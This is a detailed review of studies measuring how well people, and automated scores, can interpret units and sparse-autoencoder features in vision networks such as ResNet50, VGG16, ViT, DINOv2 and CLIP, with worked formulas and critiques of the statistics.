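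A direction could be easy to recognise but irrelevant to what the network does. Colin and colleagues therefore measured how sensitive the network's output is to small changes in each neuron and each direction. They found no significant difference between neurons and directions in ResNet50, while VGG16's output was slightly more sensitive to changes in the directions.

Colin and colleagues' first experiment had a weakness they call a semantic confound. For example, if a unit responds to fish scales, the strong reference images might all show fish and the weak ones dogs, so a participant could match fish with fish without noticing the scales. In the second experiment, they chose weak reference images from the same ImageNet categories as the strong ones. If those categories had too few suitable images, they moved up the WordNet tree to broader categories. The third experiment used the same method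 on VGG16.

| Experiment | Network | Weak reference images | Dictionary elements | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | Any category | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| II | ResNet50 | Similar categories | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| III | VGG16 | Similar categories | 81.5% | 77.1% |

People did better with dictionary elements in all three experiments. In ResNet50, the advantage grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points when the experimenters made it harder to match by category, so category matching probably doesn't explain it. But after looking through the trials, Colin and colleagues judged that this control had only partly worked.

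These elements also differ from the SAE features that most of this report covers. Each element came from a set of ten directions learned from the top images of one neuron in a convolutional network. An SAE learns thousands of features from all kinds of images, usually in a transformer, and many of them could be harder to recognise. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that researchers often evaluate vision SAEs without asking people.

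### Depth and the choice of basis

Dictionary elements from deeper layers were easier to recognise. The correlation between accuracy and depth was 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons, it was 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Colin and colleagues conclude that a dictionary's advantage grows with depth, but they did not directly test whether the correlations for dictionary elements and neurons differed. The evidence is stronger for ResNet50, since the two correlations for VGG16 are not far apart.

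The choice between neurons and dictionary elements also changed how the two networks compared. With neurons, ResNet50 and VGG16 scored about the same, at 76.2% and 77.1%. With dictionary elements, ResNet50 scored higher, at 85.1% against 81.5%. In an earlier automated version of the task, which used neurons, VGG16 scored slightly higher.

Colin and colleagues think that ResNet50's neurons hide its advantage because it relies more on superposition. To measure this, they calculated how closely each dictionary element $d$ lines up with a single neuron:

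$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \|d\|_1/\|d\|_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

Here $p$ is the number of neurons in the layer, $\|d\|_1$ is the sum of the element's entries and $\|d\|_2$ is its length. In a layer of four neurons, an element that uses only one neuron, (1, 0, 0, 0), scores 1. An element that uses two equally, (1, 1, 0, 0), scores 0.59, and one that uses all four equally scores 0. The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16, so ResNet50's elements are spread over more neurons. This fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only two networks, and many other differences between them could be responsible.

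### Answering by elimination

Participants can also use the weak reference images to find the right answer. Suppose these all show corn, and so does one of the two new photographs. A participant can rule that photograph out and pick the other without knowing what the unit responds to. Some participants in the original experiment described this strategy to Borowski and colleagues, who were often surprised that people had found the correct image.

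In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin and colleagues measured how much elimination helps. In trials for two of the nine networks compared, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/32, they kept the weak reference images but replaced the strong ones with images from the middle of the ranking, at position 25,000 of 50,000. These replacements contain little or no information about what activates the unit, so people who relied on recognising the pattern should have scored 50%. Participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (51.3% to 55.9%).

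The baseline differs between networks, which makes their raw scores hard to compare. In the original comparison, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead by about 26 points to 23.

But subtraction puts a network with a high baseline at a disadvantage. Even if people answered every trial correctly, ResNet-50 could get only 40 points, while ViT-B/32 could get 46.4. An alternative is to suppose that people recognise the pattern on a share $g$ of the trials and always answer those correctly. On the rest, they do as well as in the control, with accuracy $b$. Their overall accuracy $a$ is then

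$$a = g + (1-g)\,b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = \frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy, $a$ | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy in the control, $b$ | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference, $a - b$ | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Share of trials recognised, $g$ | 57.5% | 56.9% |

The two networks are practically equal on this calculation. The control therefore shows that ResNet-50's lead was unreliable, but whether ViT-B/32 is ahead depends on how one corrects for the baseline.

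By the same formula, elimination is unlikely to explain the whole advantage of dictionary elements over neurons in ResNet50. Nobody has measured the baselines for those trials, but suppose elimination didn't help at all with the neurons, so their baseline was 50%. People's accuracy of 76.2% on the neurons would then mean that they recognised the pattern on 52% of trials. For the dictionary elements to be no easier to recognise, their baseline would have to be 69%, well above either of the measured baselines.

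The other two differences are less secure. In VGG16, dictionary elements would lose their advantage over neurons if the baseline were 60% for elements and 50% for neurons. ResNet50 would also lose its lead over VGG16 if the baseline were 60% for its elements and 50% for VGG16's. These 10-point gaps are not much larger than the gap between the two networks in the control. However, choosing weak images from similar categories should have made elimination harder in these experiments.

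### Untrained networks also beat chance

Even when people do recognise a pattern, the network may not have learned it. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, ran a similar task with an untrained control. Participants saw a group of 24 images from one end of a unit's range and chose which of two other groups it resembled, one from the same end and one from the opposite end. All the networks had the same architecture:

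| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 68% |
| 10,000 images without labels | 87% |
| About a million labelled images | 96% |

The untrained network's units scored 68%, well above 50%, perhaps because even random weights make units respond differently to bright and dark images, or to smooth and busy ones. People can recognise these differences. Training clearly raises the score, but a fair estimate of its effect compares 87% or 96% with 68% rather than 50%.

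This baseline can't be applied directly to the other experiments, since groups of 24 images may make weak patterns easier to see. Colin and colleagues' participants found dictionary elements easier to recognise than neurons, but the study did not test an untrained network, so we don't know how well they would have done with elements from one.

### From a correct choice to a shared concept

In a collection where mostly wildlife photographs have blurred backgrounds, the strong reference images for the background blur feature show animals, and the weak ones show sharp street scenes. A participant who thinks the feature responds to animals will pick a leopard over a street every time and get a perfect score. Only a different pair of photographs would reveal the mistake, such as a dog in a sharp street scene and a coffee cup against a blurred background. Weak reference images that also show animals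 would help too, because the participant would then see animals on both sides.

A unit can also pass the test if it responds to more than one concept. If the strong reference images show four cat faces and five car fronts, a participant can match a new cat with the cats or a new car with the cars. Mixed references often make the task harder, as Borowski and colleagues noticed, but a mixture of two easily recognised categories may not.

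Wrong answers are also ambiguous, because the reference images may be at fault. For one unit, Borowski and colleagues found that only four of ten people answered correctly when the references were photographs, but nine of ten did with synthetic images, so the photographs must have explained the unit poorly. Some units seemed to depend on a very small detail, such as an eye, which people can easily overlook in a photograph of a whole animal.

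Correct choices are good evidence that images at one extreme of a feature's responses share something visible that distinguishes them from images at the other extreme. They don't establish that the feature responds to the same thing the participant noticed, or that the participant's judgements would match the feature's responses to less extreme images.

They are also weak evidence that people know which part of an image causes the response. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this by covering part of a strongly activating photograph with a plain square. Participants saw two copies, one with the square where it reduced the unit's activation most and one with the square where it reduced it least. They had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

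Without reference images, people were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they guessed that covering the main object would matter more. With nine reference images, either photographs or synthetic, they were right 66% to 68% of the time. The references added only 6 to 8 percentage points here, whereas in the original task they had raised accuracy from near chance to 92%.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice between two extremes with tasks in which people point to where a feature responds or describe it in their own words.

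## Which vision models have features that people can locate and name?

Colin and colleagues used the pointing and describing tasks to compare six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, are classifiers trained on labelled images. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models, which are trained on large collections of images to serve many tasks. All four are about the same size as ViT-B, while ViT-S is smaller.

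### Choosing the features

For each model, Colin and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on patch vectors from the end of the network, using ImageNet's training set. The dictionaries had 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for the other models, and at most 38 features could be active on a patch. The researchers then looked for features that matter to the model's decisions:

1. They trained a linear classifier to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes from the encoder's vectors.
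2. They picked one random image from each of the 559 broader categories that these classes belong to.
3. For each image, they multiplied every feature's activation by how sensitive the classifier's answer was to that feature.
4. They kept the three features with the highest products, skipping any feature that was active on more than 10% of patches.

This produced 1,677 trials per model. One feature can be important for several images, so the trials covered 1,305 different features in ViT-B but only 545 in CLIP. On average, each feature appeared in between one and three trials, which is enough to compare models but not to judge single features. The results apply only to the features that matter most for classifying objects, and the rest of the dictionary may be harder to understand.

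About 440 people took part. The analysis covers the 377 who passed the quality checks. They gave about 13,400 responses (roughly 8,900 clicks and 4,500 descriptions).

In both tasks, participants first saw the same explanation of a feature. It consisted of a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, with a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature responds. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of a photograph and records how the activation changes.

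### Pointing to a feature

In the pointing task, participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to respond. The researchers computed a heatmap for that photograph too and found the percentile $p$ of the clicked point, which is the share of pixels with a value no higher than the one there. They also found the percentile $p_\mu$ of the heatmap's mean value. The score, called localizability, is

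$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the mean lies at the 70th percentile and the click at the 85th, the click is halfway between the mean and the maximum, so it scores 0.75. A click at the 35th percentile would score 0.25. Raw percentiles need this correction because they are hard to compare across features. A feature that responds to one small spot has a different spread of heatmap values from one that responds to half the picture.

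A score of 0.5 means the participant clicked a point of average activation. Colin and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the paper that random clicks also average 0.5, but this is generally untrue. In the example, a random click has a 70% chance of landing below the mean, where scores average 0.25, and a 30% chance of landing above it, where they average 0.75, so the overall average is 0.40. If the mean were at the 90th percentile, as it might be for a very small spot, random clicks would average 0.30. Random clicks therefore score lower on features that respond to small areas, so guessing can't explain why models with such features did well.

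People rarely guess at random, though. ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, and someone who ignored the explanation and clicked on that object could score well on any feature that responds there. A similar guess may explain why people beat chance without reference images in the earlier experiment with the plain square. Colin and colleagues report no control in which people click without an explanation, so clicking on the main object may account for part of the scores. It would also favour models whose important features tend to lie there.

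### Describing a feature

In the second task, participants described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. This task used about 300 features per model, chosen to cover the whole range of localizability. Colin and colleagues use the term "semanticity" for the ability to describe a feature accurately, and they measured it in two ways.

**Plausibility** is how well a description fits the feature's nine photographs. The researchers cut out a small square around the point in each photograph where the feature responds most. They used CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between the description and each square, and averaged the nine results. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with images from a different feature averaged 0.19. Using small squares gives precise descriptions an advantage. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes"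 both scored 0.312 on whole photographs, but on the squares the first scored 0.261 and the second 0.290.

**Agreement** is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, according to a language model that turns sentences into vectors.

Low agreement with low confidence suggests that a feature is ambiguous, while low plausibility with high confidence suggests that people have misunderstood it. But agreement can't reveal a mistake that everyone makes. If all the participants called the background blur feature "animal", they would agree perfectly. Plausibility might reveal this error, because the squares would show blurred background instead of animals, though plausibility checks a description only against top-activating images.

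### The results

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The table gives localizability out of 100. The first three measures are medians, and confidence is an average.

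ViT-B scored higher than every foundation model on localizability, plausibility and agreement. CLIP scored eight points higher than SigLIP on localizability even though both were trained on captions, so training on text doesn't explain the differences.

The smaller classifier, ViT-S, was less than a point ahead of CLIP and DINOv3 on localizability. In the earlier version of the paper, Colin and colleagues concluded that every foundation model falls below both supervised models. In the current version, they conclude only that every foundation model falls below ViT-B, the supervised model that matches them in size.

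The size of ViT-B's lead in the pointing task also depends on the heatmaps, which only estimate where a feature responds. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks using heatmaps from another method, HSIC, ViT-B scored 73.8, DINOv3 72.4, CLIP 72.2 and ViT-S 69.2. ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP were the bottom two with either method, so there is stronger evidence that their features are harder to locate.

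Using CLIP to score plausibility raises a similar concern, because CLIP was also one of the models under test. The researchers therefore repeated the scoring with six other image-text models. ViT-B stayed ahead of all four foundation models each time, and SigLIP was always last, even when a version of SigLIP did the scoring. CLIP's rank was less stable, falling from third to fifth with one scorer, BLIP.

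People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but those features had the lowest localizability and agreement and the second-lowest plausibility. The differences in confidence are small, at most 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but people's feeling that they understood a feature was still a poor guide to whether they did. Colin and colleagues point out that other researchers have treated DINOv2's features as a reference for interpretable representations.

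### Other explanations for ViT-B's lead

The test may have favoured ViT-B, because the dictionaries, the photographs and the classes used to select features all came from ImageNet. A network trained to sort labelled images into categories is likely to have features that suit this setting. Foundation models also have to represent things that ImageNet's labels ignore, and the study doesn't show how easily people can understand the features for those things. With only two supervised models, we can't separate the effect of labels from the effects of training data and other choices.

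Differences between the SAEs, which recovered between 71% and 90% of the variance in the models' vectors, could also affect localizability. But a poor SAE is unlikely to explain why SigLIP's features were hard to locate, because SigLIP had the best reconstruction and one of the lowest localizability scores. ViT-S and ViT-B had almost identical reconstruction, but their localizability differed by nearly six points.

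Colin and colleagues also trained a second SAE for each model from a different random start and counted the features that had a close match in the second SAE. DINOv2 had the highest share of matched features, at 84%, while CLIP and DINOv3 had about 50%. Keeping only the matched features changed localizability by at most 3.3 points, and the two supervised models still scored highest. So a feature can reappear reliably across training runs and still be hard for people to understand.

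### Fine-grained and coarse-grained similarity

To find out what the more understandable models have in common, Colin and colleagues correlated the three scores with other properties of the models. Some of these properties measure how well a model's similarities match people's. They divide this similarity alignment into two kinds:

- **Fine-grained** alignment concerns differences between things of the same kind, such as two species of butterfly.
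- **Coarse-grained** alignment concerns broad relations between different kinds of things, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass.

Colin and colleagues used three collections of human judgments. For one of these, NIGHTS, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) generated 20,000 sets of three images in *DreamSim*. Each set has a reference image and two variations, and people chose the variation that looked more like the reference. The three images usually show the same kind of thing but differ in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. Fu and colleagues call this mid-level similarity, between pixel differences and differences of category, while Colin and colleagues use it to test fine-grained alignment.

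The second collection, Levels, comes from *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024). It contains responses from 473 people to three types of odd-one-out trials. Coarse trials show three images from different categories, fine trials show three images from one category, and class-boundary trials show two images from one category and one from another. People found the class-boundary trials easiest. An individual agreed with the majority of the others 89% of the time on these trials, compared with 66% on fine trials and 62% on coarse ones.

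The third collection is the THINGS odd-one-out data, which mostly involve objects of different kinds and therefore measure coarse-grained alignment.

### What the more understandable models have in common

The correlations across the six models were:

| Property of the model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Dividing a scene into labelled regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
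| Grouping patches into objects | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Attending to the same regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Fine-grained alignment (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Fine-grained alignment (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Coarse-grained alignment (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Coarse-grained alignment (THINGS) | **0.84** | **0.85** | **0.85** |
| Locality of activations | **0.91** | **0.99** | **0.82** |

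Bold marks the values that are statistically significant at the 5% level. The paper calls all of them Spearman rank correlations, but some can't be. With six models and no ties, a rank correlation can be 0.77, 0.83, 0.89 or 0.94, but nothing in between.

An ordinary correlation across six models has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that task performance and interpretability are largely unrelated, but six models are too few to establish this. All six correlations with classification and scene division are negative, and the strongest, −0.77, is close to that threshold. The results are consistent with no relation, but also with a fairly strong trade-off.

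### Features that respond to small areas

Locality had the strongest link to all but one of the scores. It measures how concentrated a feature's activation is in a few parts of an image. Colin and colleagues computed it by applying the formula for $H(d)$, used earlier for dictionary elements and neurons, to the pixels of a heatmap. A feature that responds equally everywhere has a locality of 0, and one that responds at a single pixel has a locality of 1. Colin and colleagues suggest that a small active area shows people something definite, such as an object part, while a large one leaves them guessing what its contents have in common.

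The pointing task may exaggerate this link, because some familiar concepts have no particular location. A perfect "fog" feature would respond almost equally across a photograph of a foggy field. The small differences in the heatmap would be mostly noise, so a participant who fully understood the feature could still score poorly.

But locality also correlated with plausibility and agreement, which don't depend on where people click. The squares used to score plausibility are centred on the heatmap's peak, which could favour features with small active areas. Scoring whole photographs instead didn't change the order of the foundation models, so this probably isn't the main reason for the correlation.

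DINOv3's score seems to support the explanation. It was almost nine points above DINOv2's, and DINOv3's training includes a loss meant to keep its patch vectors spatially precise. But the two models differ in many other ways, including their training data. In a smaller study by the same group, DINOv3 scored 78.1 and DINOv2 scored 71.2, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### How secure is the link with coarse alignment?

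*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a 2026 conference paper by Colin, Oliver and Serre, lists the alignment scores behind the correlations with localizability. On NIGHTS, the six models agreed with people on 83.5% to 87.8% of choices. On THINGS, agreement ranged from 40.8% for SigLIP to 50.7% for CLIP. The narrower range on NIGHTS makes a correlation harder to detect, which may explain part of the contrast between fine and coarse alignment.

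The paper's figures also confirm that 0.84 is a Pearson correlation. The rank correlation, using the localizability scores in the table above, is 0.77, which isn't significant. The conference paper gives DINOv3 a localizability of 80 instead of 79.6, which puts it just ahead of CLIP and lowers the rank correlation to 0.60. The Pearson correlation also depends on which models the study includes. Without ViT-B, it would be 0.77, below the 0.88 needed for significance with five models.

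A more serious problem is that another group measured coarse alignment and got the opposite order:

| Agreement with people on THINGS | ViT-S | ViT-B | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues | 47.5% | 50.6% | 40.8% | 41.9% |
| Muttenthaler and colleagues | 39.3% | 34.9% | 43.2% | 51.2% |

For these four models, localizability correlates at 0.99 with the first row and −0.89 with the second. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained their own supervised networks, so the two studies did not test exactly the same ViT-S and ViT-B. That can't explain the nine-point gap for DINOv2, which is a released model. The gap probably comes from how each group extracted and compared the vectors. Until someone settles which measurement is better, we can't even be confident whether the relation is positive or negative.

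The number of tests is another reason for caution. The paper reports 33 correlations between the three scores and properties of the models, including some additional measures of locality and alignment. Seven are significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce one or two. After a strict (Bonferroni) correction for 33 tests, only the correlation of 0.99 between locality and plausibility remains significant.

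The properties also tend to occur together, as Colin and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, the share of variance that each SAE recovers correlates at −0.76 with localizability, although nobody suggests that accurate reconstruction makes features harder to find. Comparing six existing models can suggest a cause, but testing it requires changing one property of a model while holding the others fixed.

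### Training DINOv2 on human judgments

In a workshop paper, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, come closer to such a test. They compared DINOv2 with a version that Fu and colleagues had trained further on the NIGHTS judgments. This training changes the distances between image vectors, where the distance $d$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, give the loss, which for each set of three images amounts to

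$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; 0.05 - (d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{chosen}})\bigr)$$

Here $d_{\text{chosen}}$ is the distance from the reference to the variation people chose, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to the other variation. If these are 0.28 and 0.30, the model already agrees with people, but the chosen variation is closer by only 0.02, so the loss is 0.03. Training reduces the loss until the chosen variation is closer by at least 0.05.

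The researchers trained a new SAE for each model and ran the pointing task, with 119 participants in the analysis:

| Model | Alignment on NIGHTS | Localizability | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 71.2 | 84.0% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 78.1 | 83.9% |
| DINOv2 trained on NIGHTS | 95.5% | 86.8 | 77.0% |

Training on human judgments raised DINOv2's localizability by more than 15 points, to about the level of the supervised ViT-B in the larger study. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across unrelated models because both versions of DINOv2 have the same architecture and original training.

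This result also complicates the conclusion that only coarse alignment matters, because Colin and colleagues classify the NIGHTS judgments as fine-grained. Perhaps the models without this training differed too little on NIGHTS to show an effect, whereas training raised alignment by almost nine points. Or the training may have helped by making features more local. On inspection, the new features did respond to smaller areas and seemed to depend less on context. They also looked less rich, so people may have found them easier to locate partly because they represent simpler things.

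The improvement came with a seven-point drop in ImageNet accuracy, which fits the negative correlations in the larger study. Adding this model to the other six would change the correlation between accuracy and localizability from −0.48 to −0.61, still too weak to be significant with seven models. Sundaram and colleagues found that training on NIGHTS made models worse at classifying natural images, but improved counting in 35 of 36 comparisons and dividing scenes into regions in 16 of 20.

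The study doesn't show that the human judgments made the features more local, because it had no control that used the same images with choices generated by another model. Further training on those choices might have had the same effect. The study also didn't test whether people could describe the new features.

### A better test of coarse alignment

Muttenthaler and colleagues have already trained the models that a test of coarse alignment would need. Their method, AligNet, spreads a limited set of human judgments over many more images:

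1. They fitted a linear transformation to SigLIP's vectors so that its similarities matched human choices on THINGS. This raised its agreement with people from 44% to 62%.
2. They used the transformed vectors to group ImageNet's images into clusters.
3. They formed ten million sets of three images, two from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the transformed model's judgment of each set.
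4. They trained other vision models to reproduce these judgments, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

Before AligNet training, the supervised ViT-B placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards it placed them near other animals. Its agreement with people on the coarse trials of Levels rose from 36% to 68%. Unlike training on NIGHTS, AligNet usually improved classification accuracy, at least when models had only one labelled example per class (32 of 40 comparisons).

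Muttenthaler and colleagues also ran the kind of control that the NIGHTS study lacks. They repeated the procedure without first fitting SigLIP to human choices, and ViT-B's agreement on the coarse trials still rose to 56%. About 20 points of the 32-point gain therefore came from learning another model's similarities, and the rest came from the human judgments.

Training on a few broad classes may be a simpler way to raise coarse alignment. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that a network trained on eight broad classes derived from CLIP matched the THINGS similarities better than every pretrained model it was compared with.

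A model can agree better with human similarity judgments without having features that people can understand, since very different features can produce the same similarities. Colin and colleagues note that research on aligned models has usually treated better predictions of human judgments as a sign of interpretability, without testing interpretability directly. Running the pointing and describing tasks on the original ViT-B, the AligNet version and the control would show whether coarse alignment makes features easier to understand, and how much of any effect comes from human judgments.

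## Can automatic scores replace human judges?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. The 2023 comparison of nine networks cost about $12,000 and covered 767 units, while a single SAE can have more than 12,000 features. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimated in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) that testing every unit of 835 vision models on people would cost over a billion dollars. Researchers have therefore tried replacing human judges with programs that measure how alike a feature's images are, take the forced-choice test, or describe the feature in words and predict its activations from the description.

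### How alike are a feature's images?

Pach and colleagues proposed the monosemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. It is high if the images that activate a feature resemble one another. Computing it takes four steps:

1. Record the feature's activation on every image in a large collection and rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. Call the result for image $n$ $\tilde a_n$.
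2. Use a second vision encoder, the judge, to turn each image into a vector, and compute the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of every pair of images.
3. Give each pair the weight $\tilde a_n \tilde a_m$, so that a pair counts only if both images activate the feature.
4. Take the weighted average of the similarities:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

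For example, suppose a feature is active on three of ten images. Two show parrots, with activations of 1 and 0.8, and one shows a ruler, with 0.2.

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parrots | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.720 |
| First parrot and ruler | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| Second parrot and ruler | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.032 |
| Total | 1.16 | | 0.772 |

The score is 0.772/1.16 = 0.67. This is higher than the plain average of the three similarities, 0.40, because the ruler barely activates the feature and so gets little weight.

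An earlier version of the paper gives a different formula, which divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. Ten images form 45 pairs, so the same feature would score 0.772/45 = 0.02. No feature active on only a few images could score well by that formula. Yet both versions report the same scores, some as high as 1.00, so these must come from the weighted average.

### What the user study checked

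To compare the score with human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed people two grids of images and asked which looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Each grid held the 16 images that most strongly activate one SAE feature or one ordinary neuron. The study covered 1,000 pairs and 71 people. Three people judged each pair, and the majority answer counted.

The majority chose the grid with the higher score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and rose to 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

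The overall figure assumes that differences of every size up to 0.9 are equally common, which isn't true in a real dictionary. In one of the study's SAEs, scores averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.19. If the scores were normally distributed, more than half of all pairs of features would differ by less than 0.2, and the score would agree with people on only about 70% of pairs.

The study also tested only whether the images were alike, so the background-blur feature could get high ratings from both the human judges and the automatic score because its top images all show animals.

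### Broad concepts and ordinary neurons score low

Some features with a clear meaning get a low monosemanticity score. A perfect "animal" feature would score only modestly, because a spider, a fish and a horse look very different. Features for close-ups of koalas and for hockey scored about 0.9. In the SAE that Pach and colleagues trained on species photographs, the average score rose from 0.06 at the first level, meant for the most general features, to 0.24 at the last.

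The score also puts ordinary neurons at a disadvantage. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most images, but a neuron usually has a middling value. After rescaling, nearly every pair of images therefore gets a substantial weight in the neuron's score, which is then close to the average similarity of two random images, whatever the neuron's top images show. This probably explains why the best and the worst of CLIP's neurons both scored 0.01. SAE features scored much higher, but part of that gap comes from sparsity. Klotz and colleagues found that the average score barely separates trained SAEs from random activations.

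The scores also depend heavily on which encoder is the judge. CLIP's neurons averaged 0.01 with DINOv2 as the judge and 0.48 with a smaller version of CLIP. Both judges agreed with people about equally often, so the choice may matter little for ranking features. But a score of 0.5 can't be interpreted without knowing which encoder was the judge.

### A program takes the forced-choice test

Zimmermann and colleagues gave the forced-choice test to a program, which works from the same images as a person: nine strong references, nine weak references and two new photographs. The program measures similarity with DreamSim, which combines several vision encoders that Fu and colleagues trained further on human similarity judgments. For each new photograph $q$, it computes

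$$D(q) = \text{average similarity to the strong references} - \text{average similarity to the weak references}$$

It then converts the difference between the two photographs into a probability of answering correctly:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(D(q_+) - D(q_-))}}$$

Here $q_+$ is the photograph that activates the unit strongly, $q_-$ is the other one, and $c$ is a constant that Zimmermann and colleagues set using 5% of the units that people had already judged. The average of $p$ over 20 trials is the Machine Interpretability Score.

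For example, suppose $q_+$ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, so $D(q_+) = 0.3$. For $q_-$, the similarities are 0.35 and 0.45, so $D(q_-) = -0.1$. With $c = 6$, the probability of a correct answer is 0.92.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* used an earlier version of the idea, with only the strong references and the highest of the nine similarities instead of the average. This matters for polysemantic units. Suppose the references show five car fronts and four cat faces, and a new car has a similarity of 0.8 to each car and 0.2 to each cat. The highest similarity is 0.8, the same as for a unit that responds only to cars, while the average is 0.53.

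### How well the program predicts people

Across the 767 units from the nine networks, the score correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy. At most 30 or so people judged each unit, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that the resulting noise limits the correlation to about 0.82, which leaves almost no room for improvement on these data.

They also made predictions before collecting new human data. In GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) and ResNet-50, they scored all the units that nobody had tested and picked the 42 highest and the 42 lowest in each network. The scores averaged 0.99 for the highest units and about 0.6 for the lowest. When 236 people took the test, their accuracy was close to these values. This is the best evidence so far that an automatic score can replace human judges in this task.

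A less accurate similarity model can still seem to match human judgments if researchers compare only the average scores of whole networks. With two older models, the correlation with human results across units fell to about 0.5 for LPIPS and 0.7 for DISTS, but the average scores of the nine networks still followed the human results closely.

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Models that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower-scoring units, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. The human experiment had shown no such relation, perhaps because it included only nine networks.

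Zimmermann and colleagues also followed a ResNet-50 through its training. The untrained network already scored above chance, apparently because its units responded to colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suspect the network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a falling score doesn't mean the network is getting worse at representing human categories.

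Dictionaries played only a small part in this work. In one layer of GoogLeNet, where the neurons already scored 0.91, SAEs brought no clear benefit. In a layer of ResNet-50, they raised the score from 0.85 to as much as 0.92. Nobody tested these SAE features with people, so the evidence that the score matches human performance covers only neurons.

The program also has the weaknesses of the test. Its formula includes similarity to the weak references, so it can answer by elimination, as people do. Suppose we replace the strong references in the example with uninformative images that have a similarity of 0.4 to both new photographs. $D$ is then 0.1 for one and −0.05 for the other, and the program still has a 71% chance of answering correctly.

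### Odd-one-out tests without people

*AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) proposes using DreamSim or LPIPS as the participant in an odd-one-out task, to check whether the images that most strongly activate a feature look consistent. A second version of the task compares features to estimate how many distinct concepts a set of them covers. The monosemanticity score doesn't measure this, so a dictionary with a hundred copies of a "koala" feature would get an excellent average. The conference abstract gives no results, so it is unclear how well either test agrees with people.

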